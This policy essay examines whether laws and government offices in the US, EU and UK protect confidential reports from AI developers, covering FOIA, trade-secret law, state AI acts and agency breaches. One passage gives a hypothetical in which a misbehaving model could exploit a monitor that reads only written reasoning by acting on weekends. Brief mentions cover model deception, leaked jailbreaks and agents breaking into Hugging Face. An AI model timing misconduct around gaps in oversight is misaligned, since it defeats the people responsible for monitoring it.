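*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that hiding the rules gives a competitive advantage to the large companies that have read them. People briefed on the framework told Axios that it does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities that bring a model under review. A smaller developer can't tell whether its next model will come under review, or prepare for the review if it does.

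Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the test results or even reveal who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because Sam Altman chose to mention it.

Protect Democracy, the nonprofit behind the lawsuit over these documents, worries more about the government than about the companies. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it objects that the executive branch is choosing which products companies may release, without oversight from Congress or outside experts, and that this administration has retaliated against AI companies before. "Choosing" may overstate the government's power, since the framework is officially voluntary. But without the text, outsiders can't measure how much pressure the government is putting on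 companies.

The lawsuit has produced very little so far. In September the government handed over 132 pages, almost entirely redacted (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response, which totalled 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026).

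The government's reasons for withholding the records differed from one record to another. Of the 60 pages, 46 were messages telling developers which partners could have early access to a model. The government withheld these partly as confidential commercial information, because it had taken the names from customer lists that companies supplied. This was reasonable, since a rival would value such a list. It should also reassure companies that officials will defend their information against a records request.

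The framework itself takes up only seven pages, and the government did not cite commercial confidentiality as a reason for withholding them. It cited national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the privacy of its own deliberations. The national-security exemption applies to classified material, but Constantin had reported in August that the framework was not classified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain classified passages. But they also said they could not separate out any part for release, which is hard to believe of a document meant to cover such matters as intellectual property and nondisclosure.

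Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by early November. The framework was still unpublished in early December, and a Reuters report on officials' latest meeting with the leading developers mentioned no plan to release it.

### When harmless details add up

A rival can usually learn what it needs from a few facts. Suppose a company publishes three in the same month. Internal models now handle 70% of its in-house AI use, up from 20% a month earlier. The main internal model is not a variant of any public model. It scores 15 points higher than its predecessor on coding but hardly any higher on general knowledge.

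These facts are worth little individually, but together they suggest that the company has just trained an entirely new model, that the model is unusually good at coding, and that a launch may be a few months away. If the company also lists "producing training data" among its models' tasks, a rival can guess where the improvement came from. The rival would still have to work out the method, but knowing which approach succeeded could save it many expensive experiments.

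Charnock and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that details of computing use and model family could reveal a company's research strategy, including a new training run long before release. Documents can expose weaknesses in safeguards in a similar way. A company might mention in one document that its monitoring software reads only the model's written reasoning, and in another that staff review alerts only on weekdays. An attacker or misbehaving model with access to both could choose to act on a Saturday.

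The reply is therefore persuasive for two kinds of information: facts about unreleased models, such as their timing, ancestry and role in training, and details of how safeguards work. Delaying publication until launch is usually enough to protect the first kind, but the details of safeguards stay sensitive for as long as the company relies on those safeguards.

The reply is much weaker for staff policies, forbidden uses, channels for raising concerns and safety results for models already on the market. Someone who puts those together gets a fuller picture of how responsibly the company behaves, which is the purpose of publishing them. Charnock and colleagues also think general descriptions of how a company trains its models to behave well will rarely expose a specific weakness.

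A company could use this argument to withhold anything, since any fact might reveal a secret when combined with some other fact that nobody has thought of. The company should have to name the other facts and show an official, in confidence, what a rival could infer from the combination. The official should then check the whole planned publication against what is already public, because reviewing one item at a time would miss what the items reveal together.

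Small changes in how a figure is presented can often prevent a rival from drawing such inferences. Charnock and colleagues would have companies report the average share of in-house use for the month before publication, which in the example would reveal the jump to 70%. If companies instead reported a three-month average, the monthly figures of 20%, 20% and 70% would become about 37%, and a rival couldn't tell whether the company had suddenly switched to a new model or gradually increased its use of an old one.

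## Whether confidentiality laws protect what companies report

Even companies that publish a lot will give governments some material that has to stay secret. Officials who want to reassure them usually point to the law, and several American and European laws protect confidential business information. Most of these laws either let an agency refuse a request for a document or punish an official who discloses one. Only a few entitle the company to money after a disclosure. A company's legal position also depends heavily on what the government promised before it took the report.

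### When an agency can refuse a records request

The federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) has nine exemptions from disclosure, and Exemption 4 matters most to developers. It covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information that an agency obtains from a person or company.

From 1974, courts read "confidential" narrowly, and an agency usually had to show that release would do the company substantial competitive harm. The U.S. Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop in the country took in food stamps. The trial judge accepted that releasing the figures could cost the shops some business, but not a substantial amount, and ordered the department to release them. The department did not appeal, so a grocers' trade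 association took over the case and won. The Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

A developer can easily meet the first condition for a report that only a small team has read. Whether it meets the second depends on the receiving office. The justices left open whether private information loses its protection if the government gives no assurance, so a company should get one in writing before it sends anything. Since 1992, an appeals court in Washington had defined "confidential" differently for volunteered and compulsory reports, but the justices rejected that distinction. A report that a developer volunteers to CAISI is therefore subject to the same test as one that an agency demands.

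Congress brought back part of the old harm requirement in 2016. For newer requests, an agency may withhold a document only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. An agency can easily show such harm for the test scores of an unreleased model, but this becomes much harder once the company has replaced the model twice.

Exemption 4 also has a gap that affects testing, because it covers only information that an agency obtains from someone else. If CAISI runs its own tests on a developer's model, CAISI produces the scores itself, so a judge might decide that they fall outside the exemption unless they reveal something the company supplied.

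### When a company can stop a release

An exemption lets an agency keep a document secret but doesn't require it to. The carmaker Chrysler learned this in 1975, when outsiders requested its equal employment plan for a Delaware factory and a government report on the same site. The agency holding the documents decided to release both and gave Chrysler a few days' warning. Chrysler sued on the day they were due to be released.

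In Chrysler v. Brown (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that FOIA gives a company no right to block a release. The law protects a company's interest in secrecy only as far as the agency shares it. The justices also held that a company can't sue under the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law against disclosing business information, but can ask a judge to review the agency's decision under the general law on how agencies must behave. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition*, companies in these "reverse-FOIA" suits ordinarily argue that the release would violate the Trade Secrets Act, which would make the agency's decision unlawful.

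In 1987, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Trade Secrets Act covers at least everything in Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act. An agency can therefore release such material only if another law authorizes it. In practice, this comes close to turning an exemption that lets agencies withhold information into a ban on releasing it.

A company can use a reverse-FOIA suit to block a release only if it learns of the release in time. Under a 1987 executive order, agencies must normally notify a company and let it object before they release material it has marked confidential. The company can't use the suit to recover damages after a release. The suit also doesn't protect against hacking or an accidental disclosure by email, because in those cases the agency has made no decision for a judge to review.

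### Punishing the person who leaks

The Trade Secrets Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, forbids federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. It also covers information about a company's processes, operations or "style of work", so it could protect a developer's unpublished safety procedures even if no rival would pay for them. Employees who violate the Act face a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal.

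The Act covers federal officers and employees and a few special groups, such as private-sector staff on a formal exchange with an agency, but not contractors in general. If the receiving office hired a testing firm and one of the firm's engineers leaked a report, prosecutors would probably need a different law. The Act's wording also makes it doubtful whether it covers an official who resigns before leaking a report.

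Carelessness isn't a crime under the Act, so an official who emails a report to the wrong address has not committed the offence. According to *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice guide, prosecutors must prove that the official knew the rules forbade the disclosure. The guide also rules out using the Act against officials who release a document in a good-faith effort to comply with FOIA. Only the government can prosecute, so a company whose secrets have leaked depends on the leaker's own employer to bring a case.

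Other laws fill some of these gaps. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 applies to anyone, including contractors and former officials. It carries up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret for the profit of anyone but its owner, and up to 15 for stealing one to benefit a foreign government. Since 2016, companies have also been able to sue in federal court people who steal their trade secrets or knowingly use stolen ones. These laws cover training methods well, but they don't cover an embarrassing incident report that contains no trade secret, and they don't apply to a government agency's own lawful activities.

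Reports that the government compels can get further protection. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, the legal basis for the Commerce Department's 2024 survey of developers, lets the president demand information needed for national defence. If the company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose its answers unless the president determines that withholding them would be against the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

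A company can get this protection just by requesting it. But section 705 covers only information that officials obtain by using it, not what developers volunteer to CAISI. The president can also lift the protection without the company's agreement, and the section will expire unless Congress keeps renewing it. A company that answers a survey should therefore ask for a promise of confidentiality that will last even if section 705 expires.

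### When the government has to pay

The chemical company Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data that it gave the Environmental Protection Agency to get its pesticides approved. Congress changed the secrecy rules for such data twice while the agency was collecting them. Monsanto argued that letting the agency disclose the data, or use them to assess competitors' products, amounted to taking its property without payment, which the Constitution forbids.

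In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, then divided Monsanto's data by date:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could Monsanto claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about safety data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Secrecy for data the company marked as trade secrets | Yes, if the agency broke the promise |
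| After 30 September 1978 | Limited protection, with public release of safety data | No, if the agency kept to the new rules |

Monsanto had argued that the Trade Secrets Act assured the confidentiality of its earliest data. The justices rejected this, holding that the Act punishes unauthorised disclosure but is "not a guarantee of confidentiality". An AI developer that relies only on the general criminal law is in the same weak position. It needs an express promise of confidentiality before it submits its report.

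Congress can also withdraw a promise of confidentiality for future submissions. A company that knows the new terms and still submits its data in return for permission to sell a product has little basis for objecting. If Congress required developers to publish their test results starting next year, a developer could hardly claim compensation for results it submitted after that.

Even a company with a strong claim would get money rather than secrecy. The justices overturned a lower court's order that had stopped the agency from using the disputed rules, because Monsanto could sue for compensation later. The government may therefore be able to reveal a secret deliberately and pay for it. It would owe money only for property, which could include the value of a training method but not the embarrassment of a bad test score. A company would also have no such claim if a foreign intelligence service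 stole the file, however poorly the government guarded it, because the Constitution requires compensation only for property the government itself takes.

### The June 2026 order and what a contract could add

Executive Order 14409 makes only a vague promise to protect what companies share. Under section 3(b)(ii), developers would give the government access to covered frontier models subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order doesn't define "appropriate" or set a penalty for failing to meet the requirements. The framework that was supposed to supply the details has not been published.

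Section 5(c) states that the order creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, its agencies or its staff. Most executive orders include this sentence, and it means that a developer couldn't sue for a breach of the order if an agency ignored the required protections. A later president could also revoke the order in a day. Nor can an executive order create a new exemption from FOIA, which takes an act of Congress.

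However, section 5(c) limits only the rights that the order itself creates. A separate agreement, signed by an official with authority to bind the government, could create others. If the agency broke the agreement, the company could sue for damages in the Court of Federal Claims without having to show that every leaked page was a trade secret. The agreement would also give the company the assurance of privacy that Exemption 4 may require and the express promise that Monsanto lacked for its earliest data.

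A useful agreement would let the company enforce the precautions a careful office would take, such as naming who may read a report, setting a date to delete it and promptly telling the company about a break-in. It would also require the company's consent before anyone passes a report on, and require the office to tell the company about any records request. Contractors would have to sign the same terms and accept that the company can sue them directly.

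The value of a leaked secret is hard to prove, so the company might want the contract to fix a sum in advance. That sum would need a limit, because federal budget law generally stops an agency from promising to cover an unlimited loss, and an office with a budget of $10 million can't credibly offer $2 billion.

Protection also depends on the type of contract. CAISI's agreement with OpenMined is a cooperative research and development agreement. Under federal technology-transfer law, an agency may not disclose confidential commercial information that it obtains from its partner under such an agreement. It can also protect commercially sensitive results of the joint work for up to five years, even from records requests. This could close the gap in Exemption 4 for scores that CAISI produces itself. A developer negotiating a testing agreement should ask for this type by name, because a looser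 memorandum of understanding may not provide the same protection.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 protects the reports it requires more clearly than the federal order protects models. It exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of risk from internal use, and employees' reports of concerns. The law also requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need to know see anything about internal use, and to guard that information against unauthorised access.

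SB 53 lets the office or the state's attorney general send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but they don't need the company's consent. Once the federal government has a copy, the federal rules apply to it instead of California's exemption. SB 53 doesn't give the same permission to share summaries of internal use.

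In the documents they have to publish, developers may also black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. If they do, they must keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can.

SB 53 is much weaker on punishing leaks. It penalises large developers that fail to report an incident, but not officials who leak the reports. California's general law makes it a crime for officials to disclose confidential information for money. An official who leaks a report for another reason, such as spite or a wish to impress a journalist, may face nothing worse than dismissal.

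A company could also lose some of this protection by reporting events that the law doesn't require it to report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether state laws required OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident using the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to have deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The paper concludes that the break-in arguably met none of them. A cautious company might report such an event anyway, but SB 53's exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents. If the event wasn't one, a newspaper could argue that the exemption doesn't apply, and the company would have to rely on California's general protections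 for trade secrets. Lawmakers could solve this by extending the exemption to any report that a developer makes in good faith.

New York's general records law also applies to reports made under the state's RAISE Act. It lets an agency withhold trade secrets and other business information if release would substantially injure the company's competitive position. The Supreme Court dropped a similar test for federal records in 2019. If a company requests the exemption when it submits a document, the agency must notify the company before releasing the document and let it object. A report that would embarrass the company without hurting its competitive position might not qualify for the exemption.

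The Illinois General Assembly enacted SB 315 as the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill exempts specified information from the state's freedom-of-information law and creates no private right to sue. The lack of that right protects developers from lawsuits by members of the public, but it also means developers can't use the Act to sue over a leak.

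In Illinois, incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. The state therefore has two copies to keep secure. Developers must also publish their yearly audit reports, with redactions.

Arnold and Llerena criticise the states for protecting some of this information too well. They find it confusing that certain state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about models companies use internally, and give the example of a report kept within an Illinois agency. If that report showed a danger to national security, the federal government would be the one able to act on it. The criticism is fair, but companies have reason to value the restriction. A law could let officials share this information with one named federal office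 if that office accepted the state's limits on access.

### The European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act is the most complete of these rules on paper. It requires the European Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must protect it with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it. No American law described here imposes all of these duties on an office that receives AI reports.

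Article 78, the Act's confidentiality duty, began to apply on 2 August 2025 under Article 113. Some websites mistakenly assume that it began on the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), a notice from a German workplace-safety body, lists Article 78 among the parts with their own start date, together with the chapter on general-purpose models. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed several other parts of the Act but changed neither Article 78 nor its start date. The confidentiality duty therefore applied a year before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

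The Code of Practice repeats the confidentiality duty in the form that developers can use to document their models. Oliver and Bommasani explain in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request. Under the form, only the AI Office gets a model's exact size, while national authorities and companies that build on the model get a range. The AI Office and national authorities can also read a description of the training process, but those companies can't. The description's recommended length is 400 words, so a thief would learn far less from it than from the developer's own files.

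The 2026 amendments further limit the use of information about products such as chatbots whose maker also built the underlying model. The AI Office may use what it collects about these products only for the purposes of the AI Act, and officials who enforce the EU's law on online platforms may use it only if the company agrees. But inspectors may copy a company's records, and the AI Office must pass some of its outside experts' findings to national authorities and may disclose whatever it needs to prove a violation. These rules cover AI systems, not models themselves, so protection for a report about a model alone depends mainly on Article 78.

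The fifth paragraph of Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, if the two sides have agreed to protect it adequately. Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, whose officials could learn about incidents that developers had to report only in Europe. A report that a developer gave only to European regulators could therefore reach American officials.

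The article sets no penalty for an official who breaks it. The EU treaties require EU staff to keep professional secrets even after they leave, and staff can lose their jobs for a serious breach. A company can sue the EU itself for compensation, but it has to prove a sufficiently serious breach of a rule meant to protect it, an actual loss, and a direct link between the breach and the loss.

The Commission can be liable for breaking a confidence. In 1985 the Court of Justice ordered it to compensate Stanley Adams, a former employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, because officials had failed to protect his identity after he gave the Commission evidence against the company. The judges awarded him only half his losses because they thought he had been careless too. The case concerned an informant's identity rather than a business secret.

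The EU's public-records law also requires the Commission to refuse access if release would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest outweighs them. The company can ask the EU's courts to block a release, but it must explain the harm in detail. In 2020 the Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release clinical reports because the drug makers had not identified which passages would hurt them. An AI developer that marks its whole report confidential without identifying such passages might lose for the same reason.

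### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement, so the general law and the terms of each agreement provide most of the protection for what companies share. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that someone gave a public body in confidence, if releasing it would let that person sue. A second exemption covers trade secrets and commercial harm, but officials have to weigh it against the public interest in disclosure.

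A developer could sue the government for breach of confidence, which doesn't require a contract and can cover information that is not a trade secret. Judges can award damages, but they can't normally issue an injunction against the Crown in an ordinary civil case. Britain has no close equivalent of the US Trade Secrets Act for civil servants in general, but under the National Security Act 2023, anyone who discloses a trade secret to benefit a foreign power faces up to 14 years in prison.

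### One leaked report, several outcomes

Suppose a developer gives a government office a report on an unreleased model, and an official secretly sells the report to a rival. The developer loses $200 million. The value of a training method described in an annex accounts for $150 million. The company has invoices for another $20 million, spent on repeating tests and delaying the launch. The remaining $30 million is lost business from customers who left after reading about the model's poor safety score.

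| Where and how the company reported | Main claim against the government | What it might recover |
|---|---|---|
| US, volunteered without a signed agreement | Negligence | Uncertain, possibly nothing |
| US, volunteered under a signed agreement | Breach of contract | The $20 million, and perhaps the $150 million |
| US, compelled under section 705 | Negligence | Uncertain, possibly nothing |
| California | Failure to carry out a legal duty to guard the report | Uncertain |
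| New York | Negligence, if the state owed the company a special duty | Uncertain, probably little |
| Illinois | Negligence, in the state's Court of Claims | At most $2 million |
| European Union | Damages for a serious breach | Whatever loss it can prove |
| United Kingdom | Breach of confidence | Whatever loss it can prove |

When a rival knowingly buys a developer's stolen secret, the developer's best option is often to sue the rival. An American court could order the rival to pay for the method and stop using it. If the rival is in a country that ignores American judgments, the developer has to seek a remedy from the government instead.

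A negligence claim against the US government is difficult because the official was acting for personal gain, not doing the job badly. The developer would have to blame someone else, such as a manager who never checked the access logs. The government is also immune when its staff make policy choices, and how much to spend on security is probably one of these. The developer has a stronger case if the office's own manual required encryption and nobody encrypted the report, because staff then had no choice to make. In 2005 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. let the drug maker Jerome Stevens pursue a broadly similar claim after the Food and Drug Administration allegedly put its trade secrets on a public website, reasoning that officials have no discretion to disclose trade secrets.

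The result changes if officials publish the report deliberately. For answers compelled under section 705, the developer could argue that the government had broken an explicit promise, as in Monsanto's case, and claim up to $150 million for the method. The government would reply that the developer knew the risk, because section 705 always allowed the president to lift the protection. That reply would be strong if the president had formally decided to lift it, but weak if an official had ignored the rule.

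The $30 million in lost business is the hardest part to recover anywhere. A poor score isn't a trade secret, and a judge may conclude that customers left because of the model rather than the leak. Even the stronger claims would take years and would force the company to explain to a court what its secret was and why it was valuable, which creates new documents for someone to steal.

### What law can deter and what it cannot repair

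Criminal law works best against insiders who weigh the consequences. If the official in the example sees a 10% chance of detection, the expected sentence under the Trade Secrets Act alone, which has a one-year maximum, is about five weeks in prison. A charge of trade-secret theft, which has a ten-year maximum, would raise that to one year. If access logs and watermarked copies increased the chance of detection to 60%, the expected sentence would be six years. Judges rarely impose the maximum, so the real figures would be lower, but they would still rise in proportion to the chance of detection.

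The threat of prison does little to prevent an official from attaching the wrong file, and almost nothing to deter a foreign intelligence officer who never enters the country. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which might deter criminals within reach of American courts. The receiving office has to rely on its own security to protect against mistakes and attackers those courts can't reach.

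Damages give the office only a weak incentive to protect secrets, too. When the United States loses a lawsuit, the money usually comes from a central Treasury fund rather than the budget of the agency at fault. An office could leak a $150 million secret and have the same budget the next year. Congress already makes agencies repay the fund when they lose discrimination cases, and it could do the same for broken promises of confidentiality. Even partial repayment would give managers a reason to pay for better security.

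Compensation is also based on the company's loss, which can be very different from the public's. If a leaked report contained a working jailbreak, the developer could have almost nothing to claim. If criminals then used the jailbreak to attack a hospital, the hospital would suffer most of the damage, but it would have no agreement with the receiving office and probably wouldn't have known the report existed.

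## How well governments have kept companies' secrets

The law mostly applies only after a leak, so a company deciding what to report also needs to know how likely a leak is. Government offices have lost companies' information when intruders broke in, when an official sent documents to a former colleague, and when an agency released a formula by mistake. None of the well-documented cases involved an AI developer's reports. The closest comparisons are offices that oversee stock markets, medicines, chemical plants, banks and arms exports, because they hold security plans, test data and product details much like those that AI companies report.

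### Intrusions at four agencies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, runs a filing system called EDGAR. Companies can send it a test file before an official filing, and some have put their real, unpublished earnings in these tests. In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker copied test files from the SEC's servers. The SEC (2019) alleged that traders who received them bought and sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million. The hackers took thousands of filings in all, according to the US Department of Justice's *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme*.

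Most of that money came from other investors, and the figures lost their value as soon as the companies announced them. Staff detected the intrusion in 2016 and promptly fixed the flaw, according to ABA Journal's *SEC discloses hackers accessed EDGAR system*. But in *Statement on EDGAR Hacking Enforcement Action*, the SEC's chairman, Clayton (2019), recalled that he learned of it only in August 2017, shortly after he arrived. The SEC then told Congress and the public, and began a wider review of its security. The companies could have avoided the theft by using invented figures in their test files, since the SEC didn't need real ones.

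In late 2020, intruders accessed documents about COVID-19 vaccines at the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses new drugs for the EU. Pfizer and BioNTech announced that these included papers from their application for approval (Security Affairs, *EMA*), and *Cyberattack* (Mezher, 2021) also mentions Moderna. The agency traced the breach to one computer application (The Star, *European medicines regulator says cyberattack limited to one IT application*, 2020). The Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant later reported that people close to the investigation blamed Russian and Chinese spies. The agency investigated with the police but has published little about how it changed its own security.

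The thieves put some of the documents online. EMA found that they had first altered some confidential emails about the vaccines' evaluation in a way that could undermine public trust. Someone could similarly edit an AI company's leaked test report to make a safe model look dangerous. If the company had already published a cryptographic fingerprint of the original, it could show that the leaked version didn't match, without releasing the report.

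The best real example of a careful office's precautions limiting the damage from a break-in comes from the cybersecurity agency CISA. In January 2024, an intruder got into a CISA tool in which chemical plants had described their hazards and defences, including the dangerous substances they kept, where their security features were and which workers needed checks for terrorist ties. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports that the agency noticed the intruder within three days, took the tool offline and found no evidence that anyone had copied data. The agency had encrypted the files and kept the keys out of the intruder's reach.

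CISA was much slower to warn people. Its letter to the plants (CISA, 2024) is dated 20 June, almost five months after the agency found the intruder. If the security plans had leaked, the plants would have spent those months relying on defences that an attacker could study. The programme's legal authority had expired in July 2023, so the agency was also storing plans that it could no longer require anyone to submit.

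CISA also could not warn the vetted workers directly, because it had never collected their addresses. It asked the plants to tell them, and offered 18 months of identity protection to people vetted since December 2015. Collecting less data can therefore make it harder to warn people after a breach. A receiving office for AI reports could avoid this problem by keeping one up-to-date security contact for each developer.

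The intruders at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises more than 1,000 American banks, went unnoticed for far longer. They read staff emails from May 2023 until February 2025, when Microsoft alerted the agency to suspicious activity, according to S&P Global (2025). They had access to 150,000 emails in 100 accounts, according to SecurityWeek's *Treasury’s OCC Says Hackers Had Access to 150,000 Emails*. The emails included highly sensitive information about banks' financial condition, PYMNTS reported in *OCC Notifies Congress of ‘Major Security Incident’ Involving Email Access*. In April, the OCC (2025) notified Congress of a major incident. Its acting head blamed "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies". The agency hired outside specialists and, according to The National CIO Review's *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking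 Security*, reorganised its technology and security staff.

The banks' response is the strongest evidence that a leak makes companies share less. *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon stopped sending the OCC information electronically because they feared for their own networks. Bank of America switched to channels it considered safer, while Citigroup changed nothing, reportedly because of existing oversight conditions, according to The Paypers' *Banks restrict data transfers to OCC amid cybersecurity concerns*. Banks can't opt out of supervision, so they changed how they delivered information and the OCC's examiners kept working, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary programme could leave.

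### Leaks without a break-in

In 2014 an employee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York gave confidential documents about bank supervision to a former colleague who had moved to Goldman Sachs. Some concerned a bank that Goldman was advising. Goldman discovered the documents, reported the leak and dismissed the recipient. New York State later fined Goldman $50 million, and the Federal Reserve fined it $36.3 million. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation.

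The Federal Reserve later tightened its limits on contacts between former officials and current staff. Stronger defences against outsiders would not have helped, because the employee worked at the bank and knew whom to send the documents to.

In 1982, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) mistakenly released the formula for Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup to a lawyer who had requested records. Monsanto was already in court with the agency over other pesticide data, in a case that reached the Supreme Court in 1984. Public accounts don't establish whether a competitor used the formula or what the agency changed afterward.

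### The break-ins of 2026

In November 2026, intruders reached a much larger collection of company files in Canada, held in NEXCOL, the government system exporters use to apply for permits. The permits are mainly for military goods. Nearly 3,500 of the about 5,700 submitted in 2025 concerned munitions, according to Engadget's *Hackers breached a Canadian government permit system*. The breach affected about 125,000 documents and 4,600 people or organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Canada Says Export Permit Breach Affected 125,000 Documents*. The foreign ministry learned of it on 25 November, after the government detected weeks of unauthorised activity that appeared to involve AI tools.

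The government has not publicly identified the intruders or described the documents. Engadget reported that hackers had obtained the files, but the foreign minister's update on 1 December did not establish whether anyone had copied them. In HeadTopics' *Canada contained AI-enabled cyberattack on NEXCOL export portal, 4,600 affected*, the head of one technology company said that a defence firm's applications amount to its entire product line and customer list. Another executive feared that a foreign intelligence service could combine the files to learn about companies' unannounced capabilities.

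Canada warned companies much faster than CISA had. The ministry contacted everyone it had identified as affected within six days of learning of the breach. By 3 December, investigators had confirmed no data breach at other departments, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal cyber agency says export system breach contained to one department* (2026). The case matters to AI developers because the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that wanted their training plans in 2024, also handles export licences.

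The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, had at least three intrusions in 2026. In March, thieves took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data from a cloud account that supports Commission websites, then published it. CERT-EU, the EU's cybersecurity team, found names, email addresses and the content of emails in the data. SecurityWeek reported that the thieves also claimed to have confidential documents and contracts, and counted this as the Commission's second confirmed breach of the year.

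On 22 October, the Commission detected another intrusion, which it confirmed publicly four weeks later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). By 23 November, it had confirmed that personal data had leaked from a training website and was still investigating the full extent, according to Antena 3's *Comisia Europeană confirmă că atacul cibernetic a compromis date personale*. No public account of these attacks mentions AI developers' files, but a developer that reports to the AI Office should ask whether the office keeps those reports on systems separate from the rest of the Commission's.

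### No known leak from an AI testing body

No publicly known leak of developers' secrets has come from CAISI, Britain's AI Security Institute or the European AI Office. That is encouraging, but CAISI had completed only about 40 evaluations by May 2026, which is too few to prove much.

If each evaluation had a 7% chance of causing a leak that became public, CAISI would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 40 evaluations without a public leak. The company in the earlier example would refuse to share its training method if the chance of a leak were above 1.5%. To rule out a risk that high with the same confidence, CAISI would need about 200 evaluations without a public leak, and even that would be enough only if every leak eventually became public.

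The closest known case involves a government employee but not a testing body. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal language models. It is unclear whether xAI had given the employee this access for government work. If it hadn't, the case is evidence of an official's carelessness rather than a failure of a reporting channel. Either way, a developer has reason to ask who in government can access its models and how they store their passwords.

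### The companies' own record

AI companies have also lost secrets. In 2023, according to AI Frontiers, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and stole information about how its researchers design models. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, which learned of it from the New York Times in July 2024. The stolen information was closer to a training method than anything known to have leaked from an AI testing body.

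In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with secretly installing a recording device in an executive conference room, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Prosecutors have not detailed what he might have wanted to do with any recordings, and no court has decided the case. OpenAI found the device on 30 September, about two days after it thinks the engineer planted it. People often used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with government, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Information that a company shares with government can therefore also leak from the company's own offices.

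Google has had a larger known loss. Prosecutors accused one of its engineers of stealing more than 500 confidential files about its AI data centres while secretly working for companies based in China (Quartz, *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*). A jury convicted him in January 2026. After the OpenAI case, researchers again called for tighter limits on what AI companies' employees can access (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026, *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*).

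Companies' statements about their security are hard to compare. In 2025, Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as "aligned with" the second of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic adopted a stricter standard for protecting model weights in May 2025, but excluded attacks by states and sophisticated insiders from it. OpenAI says its programme is designed to protect against attackers ranging from insiders to nation states (quoted in Quinn, *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters*). OpenAI presents this as an aim and names no security level or outside test that it has passed.

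### Which side is the weaker holder?

The public record probably makes federal agencies look worse relative to AI companies than they are, because agencies must notify Congress of major incidents, while OpenAI could keep its 2023 breach private for more than a year. AI companies may have suffered other thefts they never disclosed, especially if the thieves took ideas and no customer data.

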